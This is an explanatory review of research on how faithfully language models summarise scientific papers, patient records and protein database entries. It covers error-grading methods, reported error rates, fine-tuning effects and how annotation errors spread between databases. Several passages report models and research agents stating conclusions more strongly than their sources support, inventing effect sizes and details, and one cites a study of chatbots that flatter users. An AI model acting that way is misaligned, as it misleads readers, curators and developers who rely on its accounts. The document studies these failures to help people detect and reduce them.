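A language model can help graders find more errors. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, people first corrected and extended an existing set of error labels. A model then suggested more possible errors, which they accepted or rejected, and this raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. The earlier pass had therefore missed at least a fifth of the errors. But in *STORYSUMM*, where a similar method found the most errors, some of them weren't real, because the model's suggestions had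 swayed the graders.

### Designing a better sample

Graders could capture most of what a single label misses by answering two questions about each statement. They would first compare the statement with the record and grade it as stated, implied, absent or contradicted, the same four grades CuraView uses. They would then mark it as true, false or impossible to tell, using outside sources if necessary. They would tick a separate box for speculation. The wrong mass for alanine racemase would count as stated but false, so a developer would know to correct the script instead of the prompt.

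Medical researchers already separate some of these categories. In *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of documents given to patients leaving hospital, doctors record factual errors, omissions, unsupported content and contradictions under different headings.

Planted errors can show how much graders miss. When 0.4% of statements are wrong, a grader reads about 250 statements for each error, and attention can drift. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 hallucinations. When natural errors are this rare, it is hard to tell a careful grader from a careless one.

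If researchers secretly plant 40 errors in the sample and the grader catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 75%. If the grader also finds 5 natural errors, meaning ones that were not planted, the estimated total of natural errors is 5 / 0.75, or about 6.7. This estimate is uncertain because catching 30 of 40 is consistent with a true detection rate from 60% to 86%. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. For database text, most planted errors should therefore be plausible additions, such as an invented fit score for two protein surfaces. Obvious errors, such as a cofactor changed to a clearly wrong molecule, would inflate the estimated detection rate.

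Researchers should also grade more of the records where they expect the most additions. These are often thin records, which give the model little to write about, or records with vague comments. A simple random sample may contain few of them. If 10% of records are thin, a sample of 100 will include only about ten.

Grading 50 thin and 50 full records gives a much better estimate for the thin ones, but the overall error rate then has to be weighted by how common each type is. Suppose 10% of records are thin, and graders found errors in 6% of statements from thin records and 1% of statements from full ones. If both types had about the same number of statements per record, the rate for the whole dataset would be 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.5%. An unweighted average would give 3.5%. The separate rates are more useful to a developer than either overall figure, because they identify the thin records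 as the ones with more errors. The developer could then have a program write the text for those records and keep using the model for the rest.

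## How faithful are models when they summarise science?

Reported error rates for AI-written science summaries range from about 2% to over 80%. Differences in the tasks and in the definition of an error matter at least as much as differences between the models. Most of the research uses papers or medical records as the source rather than labelled fields. It is still relevant to database text, because a model can add background information or drop a "may" whatever it is summarising.

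### Summaries of a single abstract

Some of the lowest error rates come from short summaries of one short text. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for hospital doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trial abstracts. One annotator compared 30 summaries from September and October 2025 with their abstracts on seven details: sample size, patients, treatment, comparison treatment, primary outcome (the measure the trial was mainly designed to test), blinding and placebo use. Any fabricated, incorrect or unsupported detail counted as an error.

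The annotator found two errors in the comparison treatment, one in the sample size, one in the primary outcome and none in the other four details. That makes four errors in 210 checks, or about 2%. With only 30 summaries, even a detail in which the annotator found no errors could have a true error rate of up to about 10%.

The seven details mostly describe how a trial was set up. None of them directly covers the size of the effect or the conclusion, so a summary that exaggerated a drug's benefits could have passed. Omissions didn't count as errors either.

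An earlier test on 96 abstracts did count omissions as errors, because a detail had to be both present and correct. With the prompt "Summarize this abstract", only 45% of summaries met this standard for sample size. A longer prompt listed the details to include and told the model to leave out any that the abstract didn't report, which raised the figure to 85%. About 15% of summaries therefore failed on sample size, compared with 3% in the later test. The newsletter had switched to a newer model by the later test, but the change in what counted as an error probably explains much of the gap. Four of the 96 summaries contained information that wasn't in the abstract.

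Unsupported claims are similarly rare in *SciZoom* (2026), a test collection for summarising research papers. Human evaluators judged 91.7% of the AI-written statements of a paper's contributions to be fully supported and none to be unsupported, so the remaining 8% or so were presumably partly supported.

A summary can match an abstract and still overstate the research. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary of the abstract would repeat the stronger claim, much as GPT-3.5 repeated the wrong unit for alanine racemase's mass from its source.

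### Answers drawn from many papers

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, compared three models with ten headache specialists. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and each model used the relevant abstracts to write a short answer to each of ten clinical questions. Each specialist answered one of the questions in 200 to 300 words, then rated the answers to five of the other questions without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer started with 10 points for correctness and lost one for each flaw, such as a fabricated claim or a misread paper. The specialists scored usefulness from 1 to 10.

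| Written by | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |

Sonnet did about as well as the specialists on correctness but was rated less useful. The gap in usefulness could be due to chance, but the study could easily have missed a real difference, since the 50 ratings for each writer cover only ten texts.

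The deductions are more informative than the total scores. The specialists lost the fewest points for misreading papers, but they lost more than Sonnet for fabricated content. Experienced doctors are unlikely to have invented facts more often than a model; they may have written some statements from clinical experience, which a colleague could not find in the literature or disagreed with. The raters valued this experience, and several named expert judgement as a sign that a doctor had written an answer, but statements based on it would lose points under a strict test of faithfulness.

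*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, based on 268 recent reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose experts collect the studies on a medical question and assess their quality. Eight AI systems received each review's question, searched the web for evidence and wrote a roughly one-paragraph conclusion. A filter hid the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them, so the systems had to work from the underlying research.

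A program split each conclusion into *atomic facts*, statements that each contain one piece of information, and another model compared them with the review. The precision of a conclusion is

(S / N) × (1 − C / N)

where N is the number of facts in it, S the number that the review supports and C the number that the review contradicts. If a conclusion has 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Recall is the share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the AI's conclusion also contains, and F1 combines the two.

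The best of the eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of only 0.34. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.41. The experts' own conclusion scores 0.95, so the scoring method doesn't explain the low results. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions contradicted the review at least once, and nearly all contained something the review didn't support.

But these figures don't directly measure faithfulness, because the systems weren't given the review. A fact missing from the review may come from a real trial the system found. Doctors also found the facts hard to label. Two of them agreed on 69% of the precision labels (kappa 0.52), and the judge model's labels matched theirs about as often.

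Jung and colleagues came closer to measuring faithfulness by reading the logs of 20 attempts to see what each system found and how it used it. In 18, the system handled its evidence badly, for instance by presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was. Some systems gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Six of the 20 logs showed failures in finding or choosing sources.

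OpenEvidence, a commercial service for doctors, could use the whole web, including the Cochrane reviews, but 51% of its conclusions still contradicted the corresponding review at least once.

### Sources with gaps

Models also add claims when a task calls for more detail than the source contains. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* with 51 computer science papers. They reduced each paper to an overview of about 460 words and gave it to a coding agent, along with the paper's figures, tables, references, section headings and any available code. The agent then had to write the full paper.

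GPT-5.4 labelled each claim in the new paper by comparing it with the original. A *supported* claim appears in the original or follows from it. A *neutral* claim is a reasonable addition that doesn't conflict with the original, and a *contradictory* claim conflicts with something specific in it. A second model rechecked the contradictions against the original's text and code. Only major contradictions, such as a wrong number or a misdescribed method, counted as hallucinations.

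| Agent and model | Coverage and presentation (1 to 5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |

Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the major contradictions by hand and confirmed 96% of them. They didn't look for errors the models had missed, so the real numbers may be higher.

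Most of the errors were in the sections on methods and experiments, and a short overview leaves out much of the detail those sections need. When the researchers gave the agents overviews of about 1,500 words for 12 of the papers, contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper with Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 with Sonnet 4. The agents had evidently been guessing at missing details, and the newer model made better use of the extra information.

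The labels don't identify all the guesses. If an agent guesses a setting correctly, the claim counts as supported because it matches the original paper, even if the setting appeared nowhere in the material the agent received. A harmless guess counts as neutral. For a database, both would be unsupported statements.

*CURIE* (Cui, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that is closer to database writing. It uses the Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of error-correcting codes, which protect data from noise. The catalogue's curators write each entry from a research paper by filling in a template with headings such as encoders, decoders and error thresholds. Cui and colleagues gave models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one paper at a time and asked them to write an entry. The prompt included the instruction "If something is not detailed in the paper,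 do not mention it."

An expert carefully read about 20 of the entries. The models tended to write something under every heading, even when the paper didn't cover it. This filler ranged from repeated summary to complete hallucination and made up much of a typical entry. The experiment has no error count, so it doesn't show how often the filler was false. Cui and colleagues expect a better prompt to reduce the filler.

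The expert still found the drafts useful. The drafts brought together details scattered through a paper, and one included a performance figure that the human curator had missed. The expert could easily spot the filler and found it faster to correct a draft than to search the paper for each relevant fact. This may not hold for curators who know less about the subject, or for additions that sound more specific.

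### Long patient records

Like database records, hospital records contain coded values and test results, but they also contain thousands of words of notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of a September preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool built into the record system of a group of seven hospitals.

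An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.8% of them as hallucinations, or about seven in a summary of 60 units. Doctors checked 295 units from five summaries and agreed with the detector on 97% of them, but five summaries are too few to show that it works as well on other patients. Yesil Science calls the flagged units "fabricated", which is stronger than the evidence, since a detector can also flag a true statement when it fails to find the supporting note.

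The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat a lot, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the information, but a summary can be faithful to the notes it used and still omit something important from the rest. The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarised the same material twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs.

### Claims that become broader

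Some summaries contain no invented facts but *overgeneralise*, which means they state a finding more broadly than the source does. For example, a result about the patients in one trial might become a statement about everyone with the disease.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes:

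- **From a specific group to a whole category.** One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two particular doses, had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **From past to present tense.** Coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats became coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
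- **From a description to a recommendation.** A finding that supported the use of the Mediterranean diet became advice that doctors should consider it.

They also tested three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had no broad conclusion of these kinds but were given one in the model's summary.

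| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, which left 80 whose conclusions a model could broaden. When the prompt asked for accuracy, Llama broadened 73 of them.

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Across the summaries of abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope or tense, so a model could easily treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate account of a trial in which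 the drug worked. The request may also have produced longer summaries, which have more room for a broad claim.

In a comparison based on 100 full medical articles, the odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for doctors writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The doctors' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

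In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats any departure from the source's wording as an error, without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. This criticism is fair, particularly of the tense category, since many readers would consider the coffee sentence harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. But comparing summaries with the source's wording suits a database, where a summary should claim no more than its source. The doctors' summaries also show that a summary can avoid broadening the source's findings, although doctors writing for other doctors may be unusually careful.

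The models' preference for broad statements may come from how they rate such statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including ones about whole categories, higher than laypeople or experts did.

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer models for a related fault. They call it *smoothing*, which means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than the cited documents justify. One model searched the documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion in a report, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading.

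Seven systems wrote reports for four sets of research questions. The share of misleading conclusions ranged from 23% for GPT Luna 5.6 on one set to 93% for Gemini Deep Research on another. These figures are rough, because one of two human annotators agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so they worked mostly from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, with or without the full documents and with or without instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence.

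| Setup | Misleading conclusions, Luna | Misleading conclusions, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions removed more than half of the misleading conclusions. The instructions helped less without the documents, probably because a model can't preserve a qualification that isn't in its input.

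Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite when they asked models for accuracy. The newer instructions named the specific fault, which may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also changed. Testing both kinds of instruction on current models with the same abstracts would show whether the instructions explain the difference.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the researchers counted | Compared with | Result |
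|---|---|---|---|
| Zorcic and colleagues | Errors in each of seven details | The abstract | 0% to 6.7% |
| Yesil Science, on the hospital tool | Flagged units of content | The patient's record | 11.8% |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries that added a broad conclusion | The abstract | 8% to 73% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Misleading main conclusions | The cited documents | 23% to 93% |
| Jung and colleagues | Conclusions with at least one contradiction | A review that the systems couldn't see | 45% to 84% |
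| Miyai and colleagues | Major contradictions | The full original paper | 3 to 12 per paper |

An error rate can change tenfold depending on what counts as an error. In a trial reported by epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 AI-written hospital discharge summaries. Made-up content was a problem in 2%, factual mistakes in 20% and missing information in 25%. The same summaries could therefore have an error rate of 2%, about 20% or more than 40%, depending on which problems count and how much they overlap. Miyai and colleagues treat an overly strong generalisation as a minor contradiction and leave it out of their count, while Peters and Chin-Yee count mainly such generalisations.

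When researchers count how many texts contain an error, longer texts are more likely to be counted, because each extra claim is another chance of an error. The conclusions that Jung and colleagues tested contained dozens of facts. If each conclusion had 24 facts and the errors were independent, a contradiction rate of only 2.4% to 7.4% per fact would leave 45% to 84% of conclusions with at least one contradiction.

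A model summarising one abstract mainly has to copy and shorten. With several papers, it also has to decide which results are comparable and which deserve more weight, and it can't copy those decisions from the sources. It can then draw a false conclusion from two accurate statements, as happened in LitSumm's summaries of RNA research.

### Which findings apply to database text

When a record has no location for a protein, a prompt that asks for one encourages the model to write filler, as a heading in the Error Correction Zoo's template does. A program can avoid this by building each prompt only from the fields that have values. The experiment with longer overviews also suggests that records with little information are the riskiest when the model has to write a text of fixed length.

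Lost qualifiers, such as the "may" in HAMAP's remark about alanine racemase, are another shared problem. In many records the qualifier is outside the sentence, in a tag for the type of evidence. A developer who strips out these tags to tidy the input removes the qualifier before the record reaches the model. Curated text tends to hedge with a few standard words, so a program could flag any summary that drops one.

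Models can also broaden the scope of a record. One model wrote "various bacteria" when the record described a single organism, much as Llama turned one trial of dulaglutide into a general statement about the drug. Changes of tense matter less, because protein records already use the present tense.

It is less clear whether asking for accuracy could backfire when a model writes from database fields. A stricter prompt barely changed the scores in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, but their data were short sets of definite values, so free-text comments would be a better test.

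The results on combining papers mostly don't apply to summaries of database fields. Curators have usually weighed conflicting studies before they enter a value, and the model receives the whole record, so it doesn't have to search. The high contradiction rates for health conclusions are therefore a poor estimate of how often a summary of a protein's cofactor and size contradicts its source. They are more relevant when a database has a model write directly from research papers, as RNAcentral does, or when one comment field combines findings from several publications.

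## What happens when unsupported statements are reused

The acceptable error rate depends on how the text is used afterwards. One wrong sentence on a web page may mislead a few readers. The same sentence does more harm if a developer trains a model on it, or if a program copies its content into thousands of other records.

### What a model learns from the additions

Developers *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as generated question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model learns any unsupported statements in the answers along with the curated facts.

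The model may also learn a broader habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and collected 170 of the model's answers to each question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

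The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell, roughly following this equation:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. A model that has fully learned a dataset of known facts should score 44.2%. If 10% of the facts are unknown, the score should drop to 42.6%. This is the same as the share of untraceable claims in Lee and colleagues' protein captions. If 0.4% are unknown, matching the share of incorrect statements in the Pika-DS sample, the score should drop by less than 0.1 percentage points.

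The damage was severe only in extreme cases. After 50 passes through a dataset containing only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 56% of the easiest test questions, which it had answered reliably before the training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, it still got 96% of them right, because it had not yet learned most of the new facts. Removing the unknown facts from the mixed datasets also prevented most of the harm.

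However, all these facts were true. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they might behave differently, so the experiment measures the effect of new facts rather than false ones. Curated facts about an obscure protein are also new to most models, so a dataset with no unsupported statements could have the same effect. The model trained on Pika-DS is partly protected because it receives the protein's sequence and can learn to infer the cofactor from it.

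*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that help explain the habit. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers that its training data gave to unknown questions. Learning a new fact also makes the model more likely to repeat that fact in unrelated contexts. A model trained on captions with invented fit scores could therefore add scores to descriptions of other proteins.

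### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

One reply to these worries is that rare, random errors should have little effect on the trained model. Wrong answers that differ from one another tend to cancel out during training, while correct answers reinforce each other.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this on small models, using a standard mixture of half correct and half wrong examples. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule. With random errors, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer 59% of the probability and all possible wrong answers combined 41%. With the consistent rule, models of every size gave the correct answer between 43% and 49%. These figures were below 50% mostly because the false answers were slightly shorter, so the models had no real tendency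 to favor correct answers.

The result supports the distinction between random and systematic errors, although the models were tiny by current standards and few datasets are half wrong. The wrong unit for protein mass in Pika-DS is a consistent false rule, and if the script attached it to every record, the training text contained no correct version to counteract it.

For random errors to average out, the dataset must also contain enough correct examples of the same thing. If GPT-3.5 gives one enzyme the wrong cofactor, hundreds of related enzymes with the right one can outweigh the mistake, but no other examples can outweigh a mistake about a property that only one protein has. Invented numbers are only partly random, because the values differ from caption to caption but the practice of adding a number stays the same.

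An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a trained model. Suppose 0.4% of a dataset's statements are wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over all the fields, they would probably do no noticeable harm. But if they all concern one rare field that supplies 0.5% of the statements, four out of five statements about that field are wrong, and the model will learn the error. Developers should count errors separately for each field and look for repeated ones.

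Plausible errors are also likely to survive filtering. A model asked to clean a dataset would probably remove gibberish but could easily keep an invented fit score of 0.89, because the number looks plausible.

### How databases copy one another's mistakes

Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of the known proteins. For most of the others, a program finds a similar protein with a recorded function and copies that function to the untested protein's record. If the original label is wrong, or the two proteins are less alike than they seem, the new label is wrong, and another program may then copy it to other proteins.

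Much of this copying goes through InterPro. Its software compares new protein sequences with its signatures every week, and the Gene Ontology terms attached to an entry apply to every protein that matches it. According to Blum and colleagues, UniProt's automatic annotation relies on InterPro, and several other resources also use its data, including the genome database Ensembl. In 2024, about 201 million UniProt sequences matched at least one of InterPro's 45,899 entries, an average of more than 4,000 sequences per entry, although new entries tend to cover narrower groups.

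A wrong term can reach thousands of proteins in a single release. A wrong sentence in a description is less likely to spread this way, because programs copy standard terms more easily than prose. The sentence becomes more dangerous if a curator uses the description to choose a term.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often the labels were wrong. They chose 37 families of enzymes with well-established functions and checked 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to them. Each sequence had to pass four tests:

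1. It resembles the right superfamily, a broad group of related enzymes.
2. It resembles the right family within that group.
3. It contains the amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It matches a statistical model of the family closely enough.

In Swiss-Prot, which curators review, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, TrEMBL, GenBank NR and KEGG, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. In GenBank NR, the share of sequences with a wrong label rose from almost none of those submitted in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

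About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, labels more specific than the evidence supported. Typically, the evidence was good enough to place a protein in a superfamily, but the program assigned it an exact reaction. Language models make a similar mistake when they turn "high shape complementarity" into a score.

Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels and found 107 unchanged. Curators also miss errors, as with one soybean protein that had the same wrong enzyme name in GenBank and Swiss-Prot, although published laboratory work had identified it as a different enzyme.

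Later laboratory work found an even higher rate in EC 1.1.3.15, a little-studied class of enzymes. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes tests of 122 representative sequences from the class. Some of the enzymes catalysed other reactions, and the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class may be mislabelled. That figure can't be applied to databases in general, but it shows how unreliable copied labels can be where there is little experimental evidence.

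A faulty rule can also turn missing knowledge into a false claim. Enzyme numbers have four parts, and curators leave the last part blank if they don't know the exact reaction. *ENZYMAP*, a paper on how enzyme numbers change in Swiss-Prot, describes how software misread these partial numbers and linked genes to many or all of the reactions whose numbers began with the same three parts. In KEGG, 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes with partial numbers were linked to wrong reactions.

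People and older kinds of software made these errors, not language models. Blum and colleagues report no case of a mistake in InterPro's AI-generated text spreading to another database. This is only weak evidence that none has spread, because copied statements often have no record of their source.

Novak and colleagues built their protein dataset from Gemini's summaries of InterPro entries. GPT-4 had probably helped to create many of those entries. If Gemini worked from GPT-4's descriptions, an unsupported claim in one of them could now appear in training text for thousands of proteins.

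### Reviewers who rely on memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether people who already know the facts can spot a mistake in a summary. Participants watched a short animation of a car that approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

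SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an online essay on the study, gives the results for the 328 participants who passed the attention checks. Of those whose summary matched the video, 83.6% chose the right sign. Only 44.8% did so when the summary named the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Since 96.6% of participants remembered whether it was day or night, they had not simply forgotten the video, and many had evidently replaced their memory of the sign with the summary's version.

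The researchers inserted the wrong sign into AI-generated summaries, so the experiment measures how an error affects memory, not how often models make one. They studied the models' own errors separately, in 20 summaries by ChatGPT and Gemini. Although the prompt banned speculation and invented facts, 60% of the summaries added details that were not in the video, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

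Curators differ from these participants because they know their subject and can return to the source. But the result is still a good reason for them not to approve a text from memory. If a curator reads a paper on Monday and checks its summary on Wednesday, a claim may feel familiar because of the summary rather than the paper. The curator's approval then adds little independent evidence, however expert they are. Curators should have the source open beside the text, as LitSumm's raters did, or write down the key values before they read the draft.

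An experiment with text that added a detail, instead of changing one, would be closer to the database problem. Readers may accept an added detail even more easily, because it doesn't conflict with anything they remember.

Wrong text can also harm readers more than correct text helps them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who use a database to learn about proteins could be similarly vulnerable.

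### Labels as warnings and as data

Many databases tell readers when a model wrote the text. In the memory experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that how often the wrong sign misled participants did not depend on what they were told, their trust in AI or their familiarity with it.

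Studies of other AI text have found similar results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examined chatbots that flatter their users and found that detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much they followed its advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' own rankings indicated, and they swayed even people who had marked them as unhelpful.

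More scepticism is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Repeating a general warning may only annoy people. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly knew AI could be wrong and disliked vague reminders such as "AI can make mistakes".

Labels are more useful when other programs can read them. If each record has a field that identifies AI-written text, developers can leave that text out of a training set and curators of other databases can avoid copying it. The field has to be in the downloadable file, not only shown as a badge on the website. Each sentence should also have its own label, because a label on a whole description forces users to keep or discard all of it.

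As the text is written, the software should record which sentences came from the model. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember which content they created with AI and which without it, so a curator who has edited hundreds of drafts can't be expected to know.

### Links to the source and version records

The evidence is stronger for *provenance*, a record of where each statement came from, than for warnings. In *Traceable Text* (2024), readers answered questions about AI-generated summaries, with or without links from individual phrases to the matching source passages.

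| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with a hallucination | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 90% | 75% |
| Average time per question, all summaries | 1.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Chance could explain the difference for verified summaries, but the difference for hallucinations is far too large. Readers without links were about as confident in their answers as readers with links, so they had little sense of how much they were missing.

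Even with links, 30% of the answers about hallucinations were wrong. Links help only if they lead to the right passage, and some of LitSumm's references did not. For text written from database records, a program can avoid some of these errors by recording which field it used for each value. A statement that didn't come from any field would then have no link, so a curator would know to check it first.

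Version records help keep text up to date when its source changes. For each sentence, the database would store the fields it came from, the database release, the model and the prompt. When a curator corrects a field, a program could find all the sentences that depend on it and either rewrite them or send them for review. The Alliance of Genome Resources gets much the same result by regenerating all its gene summaries with each release. The evidence that version records reduce errors is weaker than the evidence for links, but the 107 unchanged labels show how long mistakes can last when nothing connects a correction to the copies of the error.

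Neither method can repair a model already trained on the old text. Its developers would have to correct the training set and retrain the model, and they can do that only if they recorded which version of the text they used.
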